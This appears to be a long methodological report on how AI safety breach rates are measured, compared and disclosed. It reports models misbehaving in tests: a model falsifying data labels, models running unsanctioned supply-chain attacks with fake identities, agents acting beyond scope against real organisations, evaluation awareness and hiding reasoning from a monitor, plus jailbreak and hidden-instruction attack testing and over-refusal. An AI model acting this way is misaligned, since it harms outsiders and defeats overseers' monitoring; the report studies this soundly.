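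Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real example from Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of refusing for a breach but rarely made that error on other models. In the same work, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, with breach rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a judge based on ChatGPT, with rates of 64% and 36%.

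Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, states that for a comparison to be valid, each of the judge's two error rates must be the same for both systems. If they are, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction for judge error. An imperfect judge then shrinks the gap but keeps the order, provided that it flags a larger share of breaches than of safe responses. No real judge meets this condition exactly, so in practice the comparison depends on whether the difference in error rates could explain the gap. For example, Model B's 4% could come entirely from a judge that wrongly flags 4% of its refusals and none of Model A's.

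Using the same procedure for both systems does not guarantee that their rates are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that contamination can invalidate a comparison between two versions of a system even when the benchmark is unchanged. A fair comparison may also require different procedures, such as separate English and French tests of toxic speech for a Canadian service, as long as both apply the same definition.

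### Identical settings or settings tuned to each model

Many testers run every model under identical settings so that they can attribute any difference in results to the model. Identical settings are also easy to reproduce and leave the tester no room to favour one model. The MLCommons benchmark, for example, sends each request to all eight systems under the same conditions, first in plain form and then inside jailbreaks, with the same configuration of each attack for every system.

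Critics reply that the same setting can affect models very differently. For example, if one model's scores for each token are exactly twice another's, it behaves at temperature 1 as the other does at 0.5. For the phishing request in the section on decoding, doubling the scores would lower the chance of a breach from 10% to 1.3%, even though both models would rank the tokens in the same order.

The same prompt can also affect models differently. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues (2026) asked two commercial models to plan responses to 200 real security incidents, with and without the company's policy in the prompt. Adding the policy greatly increased Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of policy violations and slightly lowered GPT-5.2's. The shifts were 1.12 and about 0.14 on Cohen's h, a scale for differences between proportions. A shift of 1.12 is about as large as a rise from 10%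 to 60%, and one of 0.14 is about as large as a fall from 10% to 6%.

Tests of ability give similar evidence. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that model rankings with prompts tuned to each model had an average correlation of less than 0.5 with rankings under default prompts. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), using the best-performing prompt changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks. A model may therefore rank higher under a single default prompt because that prompt happens to suit it.

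Tuning can also make a comparison unfair if the tester tunes some models more carefully than others. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) quotes a finding that adversarially chosen prompts could move any of six embedding models (which convert text into numbers for search) to first place. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) traces most of this instability to the prompts given to a model's competitors. Tuning a model's own prompt moved the larger models much less. A developer can therefore mislead readers more by configuring rival models badly than by tuning its own.

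In Chouldechova and colleagues' framework, the settings are among the threat model's conditions, and the claim determines what those conditions should be. If the claim is about products, each model should run with the system prompt and decoding settings its users get. If it is about resistance to a determined attacker, the attack should be tuned to each model, since a real attacker would tune it. The tester then tries the same number of configurations on each model, to keep the effort equal, and tunes on cases that don't count towards the score. Identical settings are right for a narrower claim, such as one about how two models respond to one fixed prompt.

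In the MLCommons results, the rate of unsafe responses across all eight systems rose from 11.1% on plain requests to 18.7% under attack, but three of the five larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. These three may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused because of it. A fixed attack can mislead in such cases, because an attacker would send the plain request instead.

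Tuning attacks on only some of the models being compared can also make the comparison unfair. The benchmark's researchers chose each attack's configuration by its success against three models on about 15 separate requests. One of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the eight they scored, so its breach rate may be unfairly high. They reported the overlap, which also affected how one attack generated its prompts, and plan to screen for it in the next release.

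### Ranking models on a fixed benchmark

One could still argue that a fixed benchmark ranks models well enough. If every model faces the same cases, settings and judge, a flaw that raises all the rates equally doesn't change their order. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this argument for ImageNet, an image recognition test. Error rates on ImageNet don't carry over to other image sets, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on those sets.

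Some rankings of language models are steady too. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reran its ranking 1,000 times on random halves of its 899 questions, and the leading model stayed first in 94% of the runs. It also reports that gaps below about 2 points are too small to resolve. However, models are easier to rank on knowledge tests because they get many questions right and many wrong. A safety test on which most models breach only a handful of times gives far fewer events to rank them by.

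In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench requests. One judge model then labeled the responses under 12 sets of instructions that were worded differently but defined harm the same way. DeepSeek V3's breach rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording. The models' ranking changed much less, and on average two sets of instructions disagreed about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models.

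DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 wordings, so the benchmark reliably identified the least safe model. The rest of the ranking was less stable. Zhang resampled the requests 1,000 times, and in 83.6% of the samples at least two wordings disagreed about whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safer. MiniMax M2 swapped places with GPT-4.1 in 51.5% of the samples, although Zhang describes M2's place as the safest model as stable. His judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six models under test, so its own rank is especially doubtful. When he split the labelling across three judge models, the disagreement rose to about two of the 15 model pairs.

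Hardt's work supports the case for ImageNet, but he doubts that the same case applies to language models. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports his view that rankings on benchmarks combining many tasks are markedly unstable, and that adding weak models to a table can reorder the others. Contamination can also raise the scores of some models and not others. In safety tests, rankings can depend on the number of attempts, since a model that looks safer than another with one response per case could be worse with 50.

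The objection therefore holds for large gaps. A fixed benchmark can separate a model that breaches on a third of cases from one that breaches on 5%, and a developer can use it to notice that a new version has become much worse. It can't rank Models A and B on 100 cases, so a table should show them as tied.

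## Why a measured rate is not an estimate of production risk

Even if a larger test shows that Model B breaches more often than Model A on requests like these, a company building a product on Model B can't tell from the result how many breaches to expect. That number also depends on what its users ask for and what software surrounds the model, and the risk depends on how much damage each breach does.

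### From a breach rate to a number of failures

Sort the requests that a product receives in a month into kinds, such as plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and emails with hidden instructions. For each kind k, N_k is the number of requests, p_k is the deployed system's breach rate on them, and s_k is the average harm done by one breach. The expected harm for the month is

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_k N_k \, p_k \, s_k$$

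Leaving out s_k gives the expected number of breaches. A safety test estimates p_k under test conditions, and its headline rate averages those estimates using the tester's mix of cases. The test provides no information about N_k and usually none about s_k.

Suppose Model B's true breach rate is 1% on plain harmful requests and 7% on jailbreaks. A test with equal numbers of each gives 4% on average. Three products run on Model B, and each receives 100,000 harmful requests a month. A breach on a plain request counts as 1 unit of harm and a breach on a jailbreak as 10, assuming that people who build jailbreaks want more harmful answers.

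| Harmful requests in a month | Breaches | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 99,000 plain, 1,000 jailbreaks | 1,060 | 1,690 |
| 50,000 plain, 50,000 jailbreaks | 4,000 | 35,500 |
| 10,000 plain, 90,000 jailbreaks | 6,400 | 63,100 |

Multiplying 100,000 requests by the test rate predicts 4,000 breaches for every product, which is correct only if users send the same mix of requests as the tester. Across the three products, the number of breaches varies sixfold and the harm varies 37-fold. A model with the two rates swapped would also score 4% on the test, but it would breach 6,940 times in the product with 99,000 plain requests.

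Testers often choose their prompts to cover different kinds of request evenly. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) used prompts that trained annotators wrote across four categories of harm and four levels of severity, and it cautions that such a set does not estimate how common harm is in natural traffic. In the terms that Chouldechova and colleagues use, the test has a different distribution of goals from the product. If testers publish a separate rate for each kind of request, a company can recalculate the overall rate using the mix of requests in its own logs.

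### Hard cases and persistent attackers

Testers tend to pick hard cases, which pushes the measured rate above the production rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results on Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations modelled on difficult examples from production and built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

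OpenAI made the set because models were passing nearly all of its older tests, which could no longer show progress. Hard cases suit that purpose, but they can favour the newest model, because cases that an old model failed include more of its particular weaknesses than of its successor's. Attacker models instructed to get past GPT models generated the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test, and OpenAI says it therefore expected the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

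A test with one fixed attempt per case understates what attackers can achieve by adapting and retrying. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a competition in spring 2025 in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents. About 62,000 of the attacks (3.4%) succeeded. On a benchmark built from the results, a single query produced a violation in 20% to 60% of cases, and ten queries nearly always did.

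Newer models resist attacks better, but their measured breach rates still depend heavily on the attacker. In OpenAI's own automated test of hidden instructions, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of queries, a breach rate of 0.21%. The security company Gray Swan tested it with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions and estimated that 8.5% of scenarios would breach within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula for K attempts, a 0.21% breach rate per attempt gives at most a 3.1% chance of a breach within 15 attempts. Retries therefore can't explain the whole difference between the two tests, and the attacks collected from people were probably harder to resist.

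Few users of a consumer product are attackers, so the 15-attempt rate applies to a small N_k. Those users can still account for most of the total if they want something very harmful.

### Filters, permissions, prompts and later versions

In production, developers add classifiers, separate models that screen requests and responses. OpenAI left these out of its jailbreak tests, so the results cover only one layer of protection and probably overstate the released system's breach rate. A filter that stops 90% of Model B's breaches would cut its rate from 4% to 0.4%, assuming it works as well against attackers, who will look for requests that get past both the model and the filter.

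Permissions limit agents in a similar way. An agent that can't send email can't leak files by email, however often it tries. An agent with more passwords in production than in the test can do more damage than the test suggests.

The target of an attack has defences too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a December test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run. AISI was testing capability, so it had asked the models to attack the network. It had also disabled their safeguards, the company had no security staff to respond, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These last three conditions made success more likely than against a real company with a similar network. AISI also noted that a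 larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results.

A different system prompt or set of tools can raise or lower the rate. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, with and without a confirmation policy. The policy, which is on by default for users, tells the agent when to stop and ask the user.

| Unwanted outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
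|---|---|---|
| All kinds, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All kinds, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate is 5.5 times GPT-6 Astra's. With it, the ratio is 2.7, because the policy reduced Sol's rate far more. Astra's rate of leaking data rose from 4.3% to 4.5% with the policy, a difference small enough to be chance. Neither set of rates applies to a company that replaces the default instructions with its own.

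A measured rate also becomes outdated. The provider may make the model more or less safe without changing its name, and new jailbreaks raise the real rate even if the model stays the same.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the measured breach rate too low. It may also behave worse if it concludes that the environment is a toy and its actions can't hurt anyone. OpenAI mentions both possibilities. When a model reasons about its grading during a test, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one the model saw in training.

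The card also includes work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% for those runs, but they cover only one task. Apollo also found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Because of that awareness, and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model in either direction.

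### When breaches do unequal harm

A breach rate counts a rude joke and a working poison recipe equally, so two models with the same rate could do very different amounts of harm. This doesn't bias the rate itself, but the harm inferred from it can be too high or too low. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, grades responses on a four-level scale that combines severity with the likelihood of real harm. In the paper's tests, training models to give safe partial help as well as to refuse reduced the number of failures and made the remaining ones milder.

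Average severity can hide rare but severe harm, so *SHARP* (2026) also reports how much harm varies between prompts and the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. It presents these figures for comparing models' risk profiles, not as calibrated estimates of harm. *HarmProfile* collects more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models to characterise each model by the content and severity of its failures.

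Judges can also miss harm that depends on the user. *Safe for Whom?* examined financial and health advice from three commercial models and found that evaluators who did not know the user's circumstances rated identical responses significantly safer than evaluators who did. A test without that context understates the breach rate for vulnerable people.

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose a measure that gives each response its own weight:

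$$\text{Expected Harm} = \text{Severity} \times \Pr(\text{Execution} \mid \text{Model Response})$$

The second term is the chance that the user carries out what the response describes. Chen and colleagues assume that this chance falls as the execution cost rises, where cost covers expertise, equipment, time and legality. A language model scored cost and severity from 1 to 5, and people checked a sample of the labels.

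They then scored harmful prompts from two published collections of real chatbot conversations. The average cost scores were 1.35 and 1.13, while those of four standard benchmarks ranged from 1.5 to 2.1. The benchmark requests were therefore harder to carry out, on average, than the ones people send. Models also refused the harder requests more reliably. For one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the breach rate on requests of severity 3 fell from 34.4% at the lowest cost to 0% at the highest. A benchmark full of elaborate plots can therefore understate the breach rate on common requests, even though its cases look more alarming.

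The finding about real requests is more useful than the Expected Harm metric, which replaces only s_k in the production formula. A company still needs the number of requests and the breach rate for each kind of request. The five-point scale also lets a nuclear weapon score at most five times as much as the mildest harm, while the real ratio is many orders of magnitude. With a more realistic scale, a rare request for a harm that is hard to carry out could still account for most of the total.

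Crimes that take few resources may also need little help from a model. Chen and colleagues rate a random stabbing as a high-severity, high-likelihood threat, but someone who intends one gains almost nothing from a chatbot's advice. A better weight would count only the harm that the response adds.

### GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulations

Most of these gaps affect a prominent result that AISI published on 28 September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

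Astra's task was a difficult cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Internet access appeared to be on by accident, and targets on the internet were outside the scope of the task. Other language models simulated the responses to everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. In the simulation, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and submitted malicious code to open-source projects. It also posted from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

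Help Net Security does not give the number of runs. OpenAI's system card, published on 3 September, gives counts for AISI's supply-chain evaluation. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention whether using the internet was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither account explains why the September figure of 29.2% is more than twice the 12.0% rate.

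Without the number of runs, a reader cannot tell how precise Astra's 29.2% rate is. The published percentages for Astra and Sol would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48, which would give Astra a Wilson interval of 18% to 43%. They would also fit 292 and 63 runs out of 1,000, which would narrow the interval to 26% to 32%. In either case, the gap between the two models would be too large to attribute to chance if the runs were independent.

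The result is good evidence that, without classifiers, Astra attacked outsiders in this scenario more often than its predecessors did. It does not show that the released product attacks outsiders in 29.2% of sessions. Few customers give an agent a nearly impossible hacking task with internet access, although security testers and AI developers do. The rate also depends heavily on the instructions, since one clarification of the scope cut it thirtyfold.

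AISI notes that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, which should lower the rate in the product. The published figures don't show by how much, because no run had the classifiers on.

AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation. Astra often considered that its environment might be fake and sometimes identified actual inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the measured rate overstates how often it would attack in real use. But the system card notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

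In July 2026 AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with live internet access. In 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. OpenAI says AISI had disabled the classifiers to measure underlying capability. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* adds that neither model was commercially available in the configuration tested.

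The 10 runs out of 122 are thus also a test rate, though they show that this kind of attack happens outside simulations. Reports of incidents in ordinary use usually don't include the total number of runs. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal, but we can't calculate a rate from one break-in without knowing how many agents were doing similar work.

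### Replaying real traffic

A tester can sample requests from real use so that each kind appears as often as it does in production. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-6 Astra, using 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees. It removed the final turn of each conversation, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each wrote a new one using the production software and system prompt. Another language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace.

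A monitor graded each new turn for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received any at severity 4.

These rates are far too low for an ordinary safety test to detect. A test of 100 such tasks would produce no flags 94% of the time for Astra and 87% for Sol. Yet a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags for Astra and 1,350 for Sol. The difference between the models is also hard to attribute to chance. If each flag came from a different task and was equally likely to come from either model, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 73 would occur in well under 1 in 1,000 tests.

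OpenAI checked the realism of the replay by asking a judge model to pick the real turn from a pair. The judge chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags, close to the 53% reduction across the whole set.

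The monitor is a weaker point because it relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's, the whole difference could disappear. Unequal judge errors undermine comparisons of breach rates in the same way, and a sample of 54,218 tasks doesn't reduce this problem.

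The replay covers only the last turn of conversations that earlier models had mostly shaped, so it can miss problems that would have developed over many steps of Astra's own work. OpenAI describes the results as a signal about internal deployment, not a direct measure of external safety, because its employees use the model for different work than its customers do. Employees are also unlikely to attack the company's own tools. But for ordinary mistakes in coding work, the replay is much better evidence than any jailbreak rate.

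Rare failures are difficult to forecast even from a representative sample. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of a kind that causes a breach half the time, and the rest never do. A million requests will produce about 50 breaches, but a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no request of that kind. If the sample contains no breaches, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3,000 breaches per million, which is valid but 60 times the expected number.

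A tester can sometimes estimate production risk better by running each request many times and extrapolating from those that breached most often. Feng and colleagues' method does this to predict the results of 1,000 attempts from 100, and a similar curve could predict how many dangerous requests a larger sample would contain. Such a forecast assumes that requests outside the sample follow the same curve as those in it. A new jailbreak or a new use for the product can suddenly make that assumption false.

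### Wordings that claim too much

| Claims too much | Corrected |
|---|---|
| "Model A is safe for customers." | "Model A breached in 0 of 100 harmful test requests, with one response each and no product filters. The 95% upper limit for requests of this kind is 3%." |
| "Model B fails 4% of the time." | "Model B breached in 4 of 100 harmful test requests. The test did not measure how often users send such requests." |
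| "GPT-6 Astra attacks open-source software in 29.2% of sessions." | "With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of AISI's simulated hacking runs. No published figure gives the rate with the classifiers on." |
| "GPT-6 Astra is twice as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol." | "On 54,218 replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, a monitor gave GPT-6 Astra 34 flags at severity 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 73. The monitor may miss more of Astra's failures." |
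| "AI can now break into any well-defended company." | "Two OpenAI models took over one simulated network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and no security staff to stop them." |

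## What standards ask for and what published benchmarks report

To qualify a claim, a reader needs facts that only the tester has, such as the number of trials, the decoding settings and the judge's error rates. Several public bodies have published advice on what testers should disclose. Nearly all of it is voluntary, and most of it covers tests of what a model can do rather than what it should refuse to do.

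### The standards and their scope

On 30 January 2026 NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models with automated benchmarks. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, prepared the draft for technical staff who run such tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The comment period closed on 31 March, and guidance that several governments issued in July still cited the draft.

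That guidance came from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members, including the UK, Japan, Kenya, the US and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* advises outside testers who run existing automated tests. The document excludes red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and automated refusal tests. It also excludes tests of agents and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. These exclusions cover nearly every test that produces a breach rate.

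ISED, Canada's industry ministry, takes a broader view. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is a blog post with principles for all kinds of evaluators, and it discusses jailbreak tests directly. This table compares the two on six of the facts a reader needs:

| Fact | International Network | ISED |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, provider, known serving details, safeguards on or off | Version, and any setting that could change the result |
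| Trials | Several per item; state the number and how the tester combined them | State whether the result describes one try or many |
| Decoding | Temperature, top-p and top-k, with reasons; reasoning effort | Temperature, system prompt and user prompts |
| Judge | Check its labels against human judgements on a representative sample | Its version and prompt, and how far people checked it |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Confidence intervals in almost all evaluations |
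| Logs | Keep full logs of the test and of the judge | Not mentioned |

The network asks testers to keep their logs but not to publish them. ISED adds that testers should disclose their relationship with the model's developer, which is not on the network's list.

The European Union has gone furthest towards a binding rule. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the result should reflect the model and not a flaw in the test, it should hold outside the test, and someone else should be able to reproduce it. The code is voluntary, but it helps developers meet legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The three requirements are general, so testers still have to work out how many trials or what interval would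 satisfy them.

STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, covers only tests of chemical and biological capabilities that developers describe in their model reports, so it does not apply to an ordinary jailbreak rate.

NIST's centre has since turned to another kind of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, opens a draft for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the help a model gives a person with a task, which a breach rate doesn't measure.

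### Applying advice on capability tests to breach rates

Some of the advice on capability tests is just as useful for attacks. The International Network warns testers not to tune their prompts on the items used for the final score, and suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the score. If a tester split Model A's 100 cases this way to choose the best of several jailbreaks, only 20 to 30 cases would count toward the score. With no breaches, the upper bound on the breach rate would be 14% for 20 cases and 9.5% for 30. The network adds that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentage, so a safety tester with few cases should tune on a small set and keep most of the cases for the score.

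The advice on settings also needs adapting. The network tells testers to match the protocol to the objective, which for capability tests can mean adjusting prompts to reduce refusals. In a breach-rate test, refusals are part of what is being measured, so the equivalent effort goes into strengthening the attack. A weak attack understates the breach rate, just as a clumsy prompt understates a model's ability at mathematics.

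ISED's advice to report intervals is sound, but it makes a common mistake in explaining them. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. ISED describes this as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with similar questions. On average, a repeat score falls inside the first test's interval only about five times in six. A second tester who trusts ISED's wording will conclude too often that the first result was wrong.

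### The case for compulsory repeat runs

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, describes NIST's draft as treating the number of trials per item mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in which accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025 while overall reliability improved only slightly.

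They mainly argue that a single average cannot distinguish two kinds of failure. Suppose a tester runs 100 cases five times each and finds 20 breaches in 500 responses, a rate of 4%. If the same four cases breach on every run, the developer can look for the cause in those four. If every case has a 4% chance of a breach on each run, the 20 breaches will fall in about 18 different cases, and the developer has no small set to investigate. A table of results per case would show which kind of failure occurred.

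For a claim about new cases, however, the five-run requirement could take money that would be better spent on extra cases. Five runs are also too few to show that any single case is safe. A case that breaches one time in ten has only a 41% chance of breaching at least once in five runs. The requirement suits tests of consistency, but for breach rates it would be better to require testers to state the number of cases and runs, whatever those numbers are.

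The Princeton University researchers also ask testers to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, not just the average. NIST's draft already lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. In a safety comparison, this would mean publishing what Model B's four breaches contained. That takes a few lines and is far more useful to readers than the second decimal place of a rate.

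Their strongest evidence concerns transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. The researchers ran a language model over transcripts from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, to check each one against rules such as correct transaction amounts. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which the final accuracy scores would not have revealed. They conclude that judging an agent's safety requires transcripts. Transcripts are also needed to assess any breach rate whose judge may have made mistakes. NIST's draft suggests reporting item-level results as well as totals, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

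### A government test under the same checklist

CAISI is a well-resourced tester, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes in detail which model it tested. The report compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with American and Chinese rivals. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran an 8-bit copy on its own servers, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users. It checked the copy by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores, and it warns that tests through Z.ai's own interface could give different results. CAISI also reports that it switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the capability tests and left them on for the safety tests.

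The agent security test uses emails, calendar events and documents that contain hidden instructions. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model and used a development set to choose the best one for each combination of attacker's goal and hiding place. It then measured the success rate on a separate test set, which keeps the choice of attack from inflating the rate. No attack hijacked GLM-5.2, but CAISI claims only that the model resisted "publicly available" attacks.

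Despite this care, a reader can't calculate an upper bound for the zero rate. CAISI describes four attacker goals and three hiding places, which makes 12 combinations, but neither the chart's caption nor the benchmark's description gives the number of scenarios. With one scenario per combination, the upper bound would be 22%, and with ten it would be 2.5% if the scenarios were independent. CAISI's error bars show the standard error, which is zero when the rate is zero. Its capability results have the same flaw, with GPT-5.5 scoring "100.0 ± 0.0" on a set of 30 mathematics problems. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 30 independent problems is consistent with a true rate as low as about 90%.

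CAISI also attacked the models with an automated system that kept searching for better attacks, and it plotted the success rate after each candidate. Readers need this curve of breach rate against attempts to judge the risk from a persistent attacker. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models in the test but fewer than the closed American models. However, the curve covers only one attacker goal and one hiding place. Its shaded band shows how much results varied by chance across five runs of the search, not how the model would fare against other goals.

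For cyber misuse, CAISI tested each model on 30 clearly malicious requests, first sent plain and then inside whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. A model that complied with none of the 30 requests would have an upper bound of 9.5% on its compliance rate. Another model would have to comply with at least six (20%) for the difference to be significant. CAISI doesn't describe a separate set of requests for choosing the jailbreaks. If it chose them using the scored requests, the compliance rates with jailbreaks are biased upwards.

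CAISI's biology test uses sensitive questions, but CAISI does not say how many. Both tests rely on "model graders", which CAISI does not name in the captions. The benchmarks are private, so outsiders cannot check the questions or the labels. CAISI describes the model and the attack well but gives little detail on the denominator or the judge.

### System cards, a vendor and an industry benchmark

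Most of the published tests described so far report some of the counts behind their rates, so readers can calculate intervals from them. The table below gives intervals for five of these tests. OpenAI published the security vendor Gray Swan's comparison of two OpenAI models in its own system card.

| Test | Denominator | Attempts | 95% interval from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | 24 requests per kind of harm | Fixed set of attacks | 0 of 24 would give up to 11.7% |
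| CAISI, cyber misuse | 30 requests | Best of 30 jailbreaks | 0 of 30 would give up to 9.5% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent | 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 13 of 40 gives 20% to 48% |
| AISI's supply-chain test in OpenAI's system card | 499 runs | One per trial | 60 of 499 gives 9.5% to 15.2% |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks | 15 per scenario | Needs the number of scenarios |

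The two zero-breach entries are one-sided exact limits, the other intervals are Wilson intervals, and all of them assume independent units. Anthropic's margin of ±0.16 points on harmful requests is far narrower because that test had many more trials than the coding test had scenarios. Both rates belong in a system card because, in the coding test, the per-attempt rate of 0.56% looks precise, but the share of scenarios that an attacker eventually breached could plausibly be anywhere between a fifth and a half.

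OpenAI's card is most useful where it reports counts, because readers can calculate intervals from them. In the supply-chain test, the 2 cases in 500 runs under the more explicit instructions give an interval of 0.1% to 1.4%, well below the 9.5% to 15.2% under the vaguer instructions. Gray Swan's 8.5% is a share of scenarios, so its 1,810 attacks are the wrong denominator for an interval.

MLCommons was right to withhold its rates for each kind of harm, because publishing them would have encouraged readers to rank systems on differences of two or three requests. Outsiders can rerun the practice set of AILuminate, the consortium's main hazard benchmark, but they can't reproduce the official score.

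Several of the 2025 and 2026 papers discussed earlier give Wilson or bootstrap intervals, but the practice is not yet consistent. Pratap and colleagues, for example, used Wilson intervals but gave none for the four results that were zero.

### How the disclosures change with the kind of test

CAISI's agent hijacking test records whether the agent completed the attacker's task partly or fully, so anyone reporting its results has to specify which counts as a breach. If only full completion counts, an agent that opens a confidential file on an attacker's orders but fails to send it gets the same score as an agent that ignored the orders, even though it did something wrong.

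Some agent tests do not produce a breach rate. CAISI gave models ten tasks in developing software exploits and counted the messages each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused. For models that sometimes refuse, the average count is ambiguous. An average of 150 could mean that a model stopped halfway through every task, or that it refused five tasks immediately and finished the other five. Only the second model gave complete help on any task, so a report should list all ten counts.

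A report should also name the kind of test beside the rate, as GLM-5.2's two results show. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even inside a jailbreak, but helped with all ten exploit tasks, which had no openly malicious wording. A table with only its rate on the malicious requests would make it look well protected against cyber misuse.

Refusal tests also need to report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, because a model that refuses everything has a breach rate of 0% but is useless. Suppose the tester also sends Models A and B 100 harmless requests each, and Model A refuses 12 while Model B refuses 2. Newcombe's interval for the difference is 2.9 to 17.9 percentage points, so the data show that Model A refuses more harmless requests. The gap between 0 and 4 breaches could be chance, so it remains unclear whether Model A breaches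 less often. A company choosing between them on this evidence might reasonably prefer Model B.

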